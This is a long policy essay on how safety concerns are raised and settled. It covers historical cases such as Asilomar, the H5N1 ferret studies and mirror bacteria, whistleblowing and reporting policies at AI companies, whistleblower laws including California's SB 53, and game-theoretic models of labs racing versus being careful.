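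Many scientists objected to the letter calling for a pause in some recombinant DNA experiments, but *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) says that everyone observed the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They had little data, and some prominent participants opposed any restrictions, but most agreed that the work should resume under strict rules.

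The NIH's 1976 rules matched precautions to the estimated danger. The lowest of four levels of physical containment required only ordinary good practice, while the highest required airlocks and a shower on leaving. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria for riskier work. At the middle of three levels of biological containment, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The graded rules probably made agreement easier, because a worried scientist could ask for stronger precautions instead of a ban.

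The NIH relaxed these rules over the next few years as it learned more. Infectious disease specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic. NIH scientists also tested a version of Pollack's original fear by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. By the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. Berg writes that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that those who had seen no risk were right.

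The general concern was therefore unfounded, at least for the kinds of experiment people were planning in the 1970s. Those who raised it did not suffer much for it. Pollack later became dean of Columbia College, and Singer led the Carnegie Institution.

### Regret and exclusion

Watson soon regretted signing the letter. At Asilomar he already wanted the pause to end, and by the late 1970s he was arguing publicly that there was no evidence that recombinant DNA was dangerous. He thought the letter had alarmed the public and held up useful work, particularly on cancer. The pause was short, but the rules that followed delayed some experiments with tumour viruses for years.

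Watson was right about the danger, but it doesn't follow that sending the letter was wrong. In 1974 nobody had fed the bacteria to mice, and Berg's staff had all been exposed to the virus they worked with. It is also hard to say how much the rules delayed biology overall. The National Library of Medicine suggests that the pause slowed research briefly and that common rules then helped it move forward. No national law restricted the research, although legislators proposed several. Scheffler (2025) argues that events around Asilomar and its aftermath helped the biotechnology industry operate, but that may matter little to people who lost years on a particular experiment.

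The historian Benjamin Hurlbut thinks scientists kept for themselves a question that belonged to everyone. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the Asilomar conference's model of scientists governing themselves has had more lasting influence than its rules. The organisers had decided that the question was whether the experiments were safe, which left out whether anyone should alter human genes, whether armies might use the technique, and who would profit from it.

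Berg replies that most of these problems were still far off and that the meeting had to deal with the immediate risk to health. This is a fair answer about gene therapy but a weaker one about profit, because Stanford had applied for its patent in November 1974, three months before the meeting, and Yi reports that Berg knew about the effort. Mertz agreed with the critics and later said that it was for society to decide whether a discovery was for its benefit, "not for us, as scientists".

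The narrow agenda probably also explains why the meeting succeeded. Biologists could agree on airlocks and weakened bacteria in a few days, but they could hardly have settled the future of human heredity in that time. Berg doubts that a similar meeting could resolve disputes over embryonic stem cells or gene therapy, where people have money at stake or hold opposing moral beliefs.

### Rival camps over influenza

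By 2011 two virologists, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to learn which mutations might let it spread between people. Other scientists feared that the altered viruses could escape or that someone could copy them.

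The experiments were already finished and awaiting publication when a board advising the American government reviewed them. In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat them. A month later, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they later extended to a year. The board then read revised papers and changed its mind, though six of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's in full. Both papers came out in 2012.

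The two sides still disagreed after the pause. In 2014, after several accidents in American government laboratories, critics formed the Cambridge Working Group and called for a halt to experiments that might create a pandemic virus. Supporters of the research, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, formed Scientists for Science, which said that existing precautions were adequate. Members of each group signed public statements, which made it harder for anyone to change sides quietly.

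Fouchier and his critics disagreed about the size of the risk. Two of the critics, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, estimated that a laboratory doing such work for a year had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier's estimate was more than a million times smaller. He relied on the specific precautions in his laboratory, while the critics relied on accident records from many laboratories. No acceptable experiment could show who was right, because testing whether an altered virus spreads among people would risk a pandemic. Supporters also said the results would help people spot dangerous strains in birds, while critics thought safer methods could provide much of the same knowledge.

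Colleagues did not reach agreement, and the US government instead decided which research to fund. In October 2014 it stopped funding some research that gives pathogens new abilities, and in 2017 it resumed funding with an extra review. The argument became angrier after 2020, when people began to ask whether Covid-19 had come from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in federal funding for dangerous research of this kind. Neither side has had to admit it was wrong, and the original concern is still untested.

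### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things are either left- or right-handed, as gloves are. Natural proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some biologists hoped to eventually build a whole bacterium from mirror-image molecules.

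In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, and published their evidence in a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune defences work largely by fitting the shapes of a microbe's molecules, so they might not recognise or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that limit natural bacteria might not control it either. If it could find enough food, it might infect people, animals and plants, and nobody might be able to remove it from the environment. The scientists wanted to prevent research that aimed to create mirror bacteria, unless new evidence showed them to be safe, but not work on mirror-image drugs.

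One of the authors, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Others had built artificial cells or made mirror-image molecules. Like Berg, they were asking for restrictions on work in their own fields, so colleagues could not easily dismiss them as jealous or ignorant. They also acted much earlier than the critics of the influenza work. By their estimate, a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so no one had a finished paper to defend and few careers depended on the goal.

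Discussion then spread beyond the original authors. In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 meeting, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The piece lists mirror life among the urgent issues facing biology. Later that year, scientists discussed the danger at meetings in Paris and Manchester.

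The biochemist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, became a prominent critic. In *Nature* in September 2025, he argued that no one was close to being able to make mirror bacteria and that fear of them could hold up valuable research on the molecules. The sharpest disagreement is about how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror cell. A mirror-image ribosome, for example, would help chemists make long mirror-image proteins to use as drugs. But ribosomes are the parts of cells that build proteins, so making one would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell.

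It is also uncertain how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be, since it could not digest most of the sugars and proteins around it and might starve. "Confronting risks of mirror life" argues that some nutrients have no handedness, and that someone could engineer the bacterium to use ordinary ones. Researchers can test parts of this with single mirror molecules or by growing natural bacteria on nutrients without handedness. They cannot test the whole claim without making the organism, which is still a distant prospect in 2026. Because it is distant, few people have had to give up much, and the agreement may weaken if a mirror ribosome becomes feasible and companies want to use it.

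### What the settled cases had in common

Scientists who settled their disputes did so by turning a frightening possibility into questions they could answer. Bethe could compare energy gained with energy lost, and the NIH could feed bacteria to mice. The influenza researchers never agreed on a test that would change either side's mind. The scientists worried about mirror bacteria have at least found some smaller questions to study, such as what the bacteria could eat.

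The scientists who held back also usually gave up something limited. Berg's laboratory postponed one step, and the 1974 letter proposed a pause until a meeting that its authors had promised to hold. Breit's committee delayed publication but preserved the dates of discoveries. These limits made it easier for scientists to defer to colleagues whose worries they didn't share. The 60-day pause in influenza research was also limited, but nobody had agreed on what would settle the question when it ended.

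Responses to a concern depended too much on who raised it. Joliot could dismiss Szilard as a refugee with an odd scheme, while editors accepted much the same scheme from a member of the National Academy. Pollack was less eminent than Berg, but it helped that he knew tumour viruses well and that Berg asked other experts. It helped even more when people raised concerns about their own work and shared the evidence with colleagues. OpenAI raised concerns about GPT-2, its own model, but mostly failed to share the evidence.

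Scientists who proved wrong generally kept their standing, which may have helped them change their minds, though most were already eminent. People who deferred to colleagues' concerns, such as Mertz, lost more, and nobody adopted Szilard's idea of compensating them. A promise not to punish colleagues for false alarms would not have helped her.

These five disputes are a biased sample of disagreements about safety. Historians remember them because the stakes were enormous or the people famous. Like lists of notable whistleblowers, the sample leaves out concerns that people dropped after someone laughed or settled in an afternoon. Much of the evidence also comes from participants such as Bethe and Berg, describing their own good judgement decades later. Outcome bias makes Asilomar look wiser because no disaster followed.

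## Raising a concern inside an AI company

Robert Pollack could telephone Paul Berg in 1971 with his worries about Berg's experiment because they worked for different institutions and neither could dismiss the other. A researcher at an AI company, however, usually has to raise a concern with her employer, which decides whether she may publish, owns the evidence, and may have promised her shares that she will receive only if she stays. Outsiders also find it harder to learn how her colleagues treated her, since much of the evidence is confidential.

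### Disputed departures

Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including the energy they use, the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet, and their fluency, which can lead readers to trust false statements. That November, Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied that she would remove her name if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper, and would otherwise arrange a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues to say that working on Google's diversity programmes was pointless. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

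Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that it was submitted for internal review only a day before the deadline. He said Google would not meet her conditions for staying and respected her decision to leave. The company had also told her that parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place at the company.

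Nobody disputes that Google blocked the paper or that it ended Gebru's employment sooner than she had proposed. Outsiders cannot tell how much the paper, the email and the ultimatum each contributed to that decision. Google's reviewers may have had sound scientific objections, but Gebru did not know who the reviewers were and had little chance to respond. Colleagues who examine a concern this way will rarely persuade the person who raised it.

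In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting the effects of AI, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. The American legislators Warren and Trahan complained in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had routinely put such lifelong clauses in employees' contracts.

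Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. The threat is well documented, and although there is no evidence that OpenAI ever carried it out, people who believed it had a reason to keep quiet. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained that July about other agreements, which appeared to make staff ask permission before disclosing information.

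On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, known as "A Right to Warn". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists the four commitments they wanted from companies:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
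- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But the signatories also wanted to reach people outside the company. Their last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would in effect decide for themselves when the other methods had failed.

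Like Gebru's departure, OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 is disputed. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking. He says the document he had shared with outside researchers contained nothing sensitive, and that the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him because of a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. A company can have both a legitimate and a bad reason for firing someone, and outsiders seldom have enough information to tell how much each one mattered.

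The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes repeated conflicts between Google managers and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections. It found no public reports of retaliation at OpenAI in the months before November 2025, which may mean that treatment had improved or that nobody had spoken publicly.

### Resignations in 2026

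Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with posts that more than 100 million people saw. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had previously worked at OpenAI, although Fortune's headline said he had spent three years at Anthropic. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he had no stake in making the company's products sound powerful.

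Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly was therefore mainly a judgement about their strategy. He also said that senior people expressed more fear in private than in public, a claim that outsiders cannot easily check.

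These accounts show no sign that either company punished Coxon for his views. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, publicly agreed with him. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, though he said the company was trying its best. An employee can apparently express severe general fears at Anthropic, whose own executives express similar ones. This doesn't show how the company would treat someone who wanted to stop a particular model the week before its release.

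Another researcher left Google DeepMind in 2026 over a classified defence contract. In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, the researcher says the contract made no binding concessions to employees with ethical concerns. Demis Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google and still runs it, at first wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trust. He later decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so he would have a say when a safety issue arose. The researcher thinks this achieved little, though perhaps it averted something worse. A related essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, includes a warning that readers cannot verify its descriptions of private conversations.

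### What the companies promise

All three labs say employees can report a safety concern anonymously and without retaliation, but they differ in who receives the report and how much of the policy is public.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | A manager, the compliance team, or a hotline that compliance runs | The officer in charge of its scaling policy, or the president if the report is about him | A board member or committee, an ethics officer, compliance, lawyers, human resources, or an outside party |
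| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the public can read | The whole policy | The part about breaches of its scaling policy | Google's general code of conduct |

In its Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026, OpenAI (2026) treats misconduct and AI safety separately. A safety concern can be any good-faith concern that the company's technology might harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI encourages employees to begin with ordinary discussion, but they can go to the compliance team or the hotline at any time. Compliance staff can exchange messages through the hotline with reporters who remain anonymous.

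Under OpenAI's policy, an employee acts in good faith if she reasonably believes that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". She doesn't have to believe that the danger is real. OpenAI withholds protection only from people who knowingly say something false or misleading. It forbids retaliation by dismissal or demotion, as well as subtler forms such as deliberately isolating someone. But it does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. A company could hardly avoid making this exception, but it leaves room for the kind of disguised reprisal that some employees of the American nuclear regulator suspected.

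OpenAI makes more definite promises to people who report misconduct than to those who raise safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two working days, assigns an investigator, and gives the person who reported an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. After some investigations, it may also ask whether anyone has retaliated. For a safety concern, compliance staff and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can refer the concern to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee, and they tell the employee when the review is over. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline.

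An employee who thinks that OpenAI's leaders have misjudged a danger may learn only that those leaders were the right people to judge it. This review is less thorough than the nuclear regulator's procedure, in which a panel has to address the disagreement itself. OpenAI justifies its approach by saying that safety decisions often require a lot of context and that sincere people will disagree about them. Both points are true, but they are also reasons an employee might want a judgement from somebody who didn't make the decision.

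Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, describes the process. Employees can report anonymously through an outside firm's software, and the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Kaplan understood the subject well, but as one of Anthropic's founders he was not a disinterested judge of whether the company was keeping its promises.

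The public part of Anthropic's policy would not help an employee who thinks the scaling policy itself is too weak. But Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025) that its wider, unpublished policy covers credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. Anthropic said it also protected former employees, contractors and research partners, and that its agreements did not stop people from disclosing safety concerns.

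Google DeepMind made the most detailed promises about timing in the same survey. It said it would acknowledge a report within seven days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. If it missed these deadlines, the employee could go to senior leaders or to a regulator. It also said the team that handled reports included AI experts. Outsiders can't check most of this, because apart from Google's public code of conduct, the policies it cited are internal.

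### What outsiders can check

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among the frontier AI companies. AIWI and a group of experts had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version, and the company addressed some of it. This modestly supports publishing such policies, since outsiders could not have criticised a policy they had not seen. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published a complete policy by December 2025.

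Outsiders can learn little from a published policy about what happens to the people who use it. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that none of the major AI companies publishes figures on how many reports it receives, how they end, or how many of the people who make them later leave. By contrast, 54 per cent of the 70 Dutch companies in one study published statistics on whistleblowing cases. If AI companies published such figures, readers would need to interpret them as carefully as Edmondson's hospital error rates.

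AIWI also quotes anonymous employees. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. AIWI concludes that many employees don't know or trust their company's channels. Because AIWI helps whistleblowers, it may hear disproportionately from people who are already unhappy.

One of AIWI's statistics makes internal channels look more dangerous than the evidence warrants. According to AIWI, 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the American financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. But about three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had also gone to their company first. If most people report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know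 how many people reported each way and came to no harm.

The companies' public safety plans are not much more reassuring about internal dissent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written commitments of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. On governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and the company's attitude to risk, the median was 20 per cent.

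Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. An employee at such a company may find nobody senior whose main job is to take her concern seriously. A company that matched the best of its peers on each point of governance would score 75 per cent, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, though, and a company may treat dissenters better or worse than its documents suggest.

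### A channel that has to give an answer

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is about a hypothetical American government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task, but its proposals would suit a company too. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes a reporting channel, which makes leaders aware of dissent but hardly obliges them to respond, from a resolution channel, which has to work towards settling the dispute. She argues that the project should have a resolution channel because the most important disagreements will probably be technical ones about whether a model is safe.

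Hastings-Woodhouse models the proposal on the nuclear regulator's procedure for differing professional opinions. Panel members would come from the internal audit team, so that they did not answer to the managers whose decision they were reviewing. The dissenter could also remain anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case. The panel could then question someone about the concern, which addresses the main weakness of an anonymous hotline. But a surrogate may argue badly about evidence that only the dissenter understands.

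A panel also takes time, and AI companies sometimes release models within weeks of finishing them. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a separate emergency rule that would let any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger have a training run halted at once. The employee might have to justify this in writing within the hour, and a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

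An employee could use such a rule to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of this risk because a saboteur could cause only a short delay without senior approval, and also suggests an alternative in which staff ask for a halt from reviewers who must answer quickly. Under either version, colleagues would have to defer to the concern for about an hour and then examine it.

A company could combine these ideas with a hotline like OpenAI's. Compliance staff would still receive the report, but a panel would have to give a reasoned answer before the release, including what evidence would change its mind. Leaders could overrule the panel if they recorded why. The panel would sometimes be wrong, and the employee might still disagree with it, but she would know that someone had considered her argument.

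### When the report proves mistaken

Company policies work only if companies follow them, so lawmakers have begun to add legal protections. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn what AI companies do not disclose. California's legislature then passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Anthropic publicly supported.

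SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation. So does the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, which the EU's AI Act extends to cover breaches of the AI Act itself. A proposed American law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also protect employees from retaliation. All three use some form of a reasonable belief standard, so an employee can be protected even if the concern turns out to be wrong.

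| | California's SB 53 | EU Directive with the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "reasonable cause to believe" | "reasonable grounds to believe" the information was true when she reported it | "reasonably believes" |
| What she may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act or other EU law that the Directive covers | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
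| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for the most serious safety risks | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and contractors |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Explicit cover for AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |

Suppose an engineer who tests models for catastrophic risks finds on a Friday that an unreleased model can give an untrained volunteer seemingly workable instructions for growing a deadly virus. Her manager still intends to release the model on Monday. She reports this, and the company postpones the release. Three weeks later, specialists find that the instructions fail at an essential step, so the model is no more dangerous than a textbook, and that summer her manager dismisses her.

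Under SB 53, the engineer can report to her manager, to a colleague with authority to investigate, to the state's attorney general or to a federal authority. A court would ask whether she had reasonable cause for her belief on the Friday, so the later tests would not by themselves defeat her claim. If she showed that her report had contributed to her dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

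Her protection would be much weaker if she had a different job. SB 53's rule covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague who trained the model and noticed the same instructions by chance would probably have to rely on California's older law, which protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

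If the engineer worked in an EU country, she would have to connect the danger to a breach of the law. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable general-purpose models. If she reasonably suspected that her company was about to release the model without doing this, she could report it. She might be right about the breach even if she was wrong about the virus, because the company has to assess the risk whatever the assessment finds. If another team had already completed the assessment, the Directive would still protect her because her mistake was honest, though it does not protect people who knowingly report false information.

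The American bill would protect the engineer if she reasonably believed that the company was failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Her manager's plan to release the model on Monday would support that belief. If he had already postponed the release and ordered tests, her claim would be harder to make. The bill would let her seek reinstatement and twice her lost pay, but it has no effect until Congress passes it.

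These rules treat an unfounded concern much as "just culture" treats an honest error. A dated record of the engineer's evidence would help her in court, as long as she stored it where the company allowed.

The reasonable belief standard is less helpful to someone with a small doubt. Suppose the engineer thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the instructions worked. Her colleagues might gain a great deal by checking, as the earlier calculation showed, but she does not believe that the model is dangerous. Under SB 53 she might argue that a 1 per cent chance of mass deaths is a substantial danger, though the wording doesn't settle this. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a "substantial and specific danger" is hard to prove when experts disagree so widely about AI. One proposal would instead protect anybody who reasonably believed that speaking would make a catastrophe less likely. OpenAI's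 policy already comes close to this, since its employees need only believe that a concern deserves more attention.

### Dangerous but lawful

"A Right to Warn" states that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", as CryptoSlate reports. SB 53 has since closed part of this gap in California by protecting some reports of catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. The EU has instead made more kinds of dangerous conduct unlawful. Both approaches leave out many concerns that a reasonable researcher might have, such as a concern that a model encourages a few vulnerable users to harm themselves in a way that no rule yet forbids.

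Coxon's complaint about a race to superintelligence would also fit these laws badly. It concerned the direction of two companies more than a specific danger or breach, and he made it on social media. SB 53 protects reports to managers and officials but not public posts, and the American bill is similar. OpenAI explains in an appendix to its policy that EU law may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Coxon had already resigned, but a colleague who wanted to say the same and keep her job would have to rely mostly on her company's tolerance.

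Lawmakers have good reasons not to protect every disclosure. A rival could profit from a lab's training methods, and anyone who stole the model could remove its safeguards. Test results may explain how to make a weapon or break into a bank, so an employee who published them as a warning might cause the harm she feared. Confidentiality also protects customers' private data and wrongly accused colleagues.

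Companies can use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. In 2024, current and former AI company employees said publicly that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Katyal (2026; first published in 2019), describes a similar conflict over civil rights, in which courts have denied defendants access to the code behind evidence against them because it was proprietary. Katyal argues for whistleblower protection partly because insiders can see discrimination that trade secrecy hides from everyone else.

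A 2016 American law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect an employee whose concern is about legal conduct. Legislators could extend the law to let such an employee show her evidence to a few officials or independent experts who are qualified to assess it and required to keep it secret. The company would still keep its secrets from competitors, but it would no longer be able to decide alone who could examine the danger.

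## Why caution depends on trust between labs

A lab may conclude that an employee's concern is valid and still release the model on schedule because it expects a rival to release something similar anyway. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), recounts how an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

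### A game in which each lab needs assurance

In what game theorists call an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the others to cooperate. Suppose two labs each decide whether to be careful or to race. The invented numbers below show what one lab gets.

| | Other lab is careful | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab is careful | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 | 2 |

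Two labs do best when both are careful. A lab that races alone wins customers but makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt it too. The careful lab loses customers and still faces the higher risk of an accident.

Suppose a lab thinks the other lab will be careful with probability q. It can expect 4q from being careful and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from racing. Caution is therefore the better choice only if q is above 2/3. A lab that thinks the chances are even will race, although both labs would rather be careful together.

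Now suppose that every careful lab also loses m because other researchers ridicule it or think less of it. Caution then pays only if 4q − m is greater than 2 + q, which means

q > (2 + m)/3.

If m is 0.5, the lab has to be more than 83 per cent sure that its rival will be careful for caution to be the better choice. If m is 1, the lab gains nothing from caution even when it is certain its rival will be careful, because it gets 3 whether it is careful or races. If m is between 1 and 2, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful than if both raced.

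Ridicule also reduces trust indirectly. A lab that is 75 per cent sure its rival will be careful would be careful too if nobody ridiculed caution, but would race if m were 0.5. If the rival works this out, it has less reason to expect care and may race as well. This is probably the best argument for applying Leahy's norm between labs, since people who mock one lab's caution also affect what other labs expect. But the calculation only matters if m is large relative to the commercial stakes. A few jokes on Twitter may deter a university group from being cautious but have little effect on a company with billions in revenue, unless they affect whom it can hire.

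Even without ridicule, trust is not always enough to make caution the better choice. Suppose a lab that races against a careful one gets 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3q, which is more than 4q at every level of trust. The labs are now in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing even if it knows that the other will be careful. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a similar game that also becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the reward for exploiting a partner reaches the reward for cooperating. In the table above, that happens when the payoff for racing against a careful lab reaches 4. Nobody has measured these payoffs for real labs, so it is hard to know which game they are playing.

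### Making caution pay

The payoffs can change, however. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. They defined cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and expected the companies to keep competing in other ways.

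The first factor, high trust, corresponds to a higher q. Each of the other four changes one payoff. In the example, improving any of these payoffs by one point lowers the trust a lab needs from 67 to 50 per cent. The illustrations come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

| Factor | Change in the example | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Two careful labs get 5 each, up from 4 | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to learn from one another |
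| Low exposure | A careful lab facing a racing one gets 1, up from 0 | Manufacturers had to give up lead solder to sell electronics in the EU, so a rival that kept using it was little threat |
| Low advantage | A lab racing alone gets 2, down from 3 | A USB plug that departs from the standard does not fit most devices |
| Shared downside | Two racing labs get 1 each, down from 2 | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies created and paid for their own inspectors |

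If colleagues examine a safety concern and show that the danger is real, every lab learns that a race would be worse than it had thought. Caution may then be the better choice even at a level of trust that was too low to justify it before. If colleagues laugh at the concern instead, the labs keep overestimating how well a race would turn out for them.

Askell and colleagues also point out that when one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it in return, and that distrust spreads in the same way. They therefore see some value in forgiveness, since a company may misread a rival's behaviour or unintentionally fall short of a standard. Their analysis assumes that being first is at least moderately valuable. Later entrants to a market can sometimes learn from the leader's mistakes and overtake it, and labs that expect this will feel less pressure to race.

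### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that openness can make a race more dangerous, even though it seems an obvious way to build trust. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus precautions wins. If the winner has taken 70 per cent of the possible precautions, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. The model also includes enmity, which is how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

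In one case of the model, two teams each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and the largest possible gap in skill between them is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Halving this enmity between the teams reduces the last two figures to 19 and 23 per cent. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's skill than to know only their own, but it is never safer than knowing neither.

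This gives labs a reason to be careful about advertising their progress, but it doesn't show that they should hide their safety work. The information in the model is about skill, and each team chooses its precautions once, so no team can reward another's restraint. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams need for an agreement.

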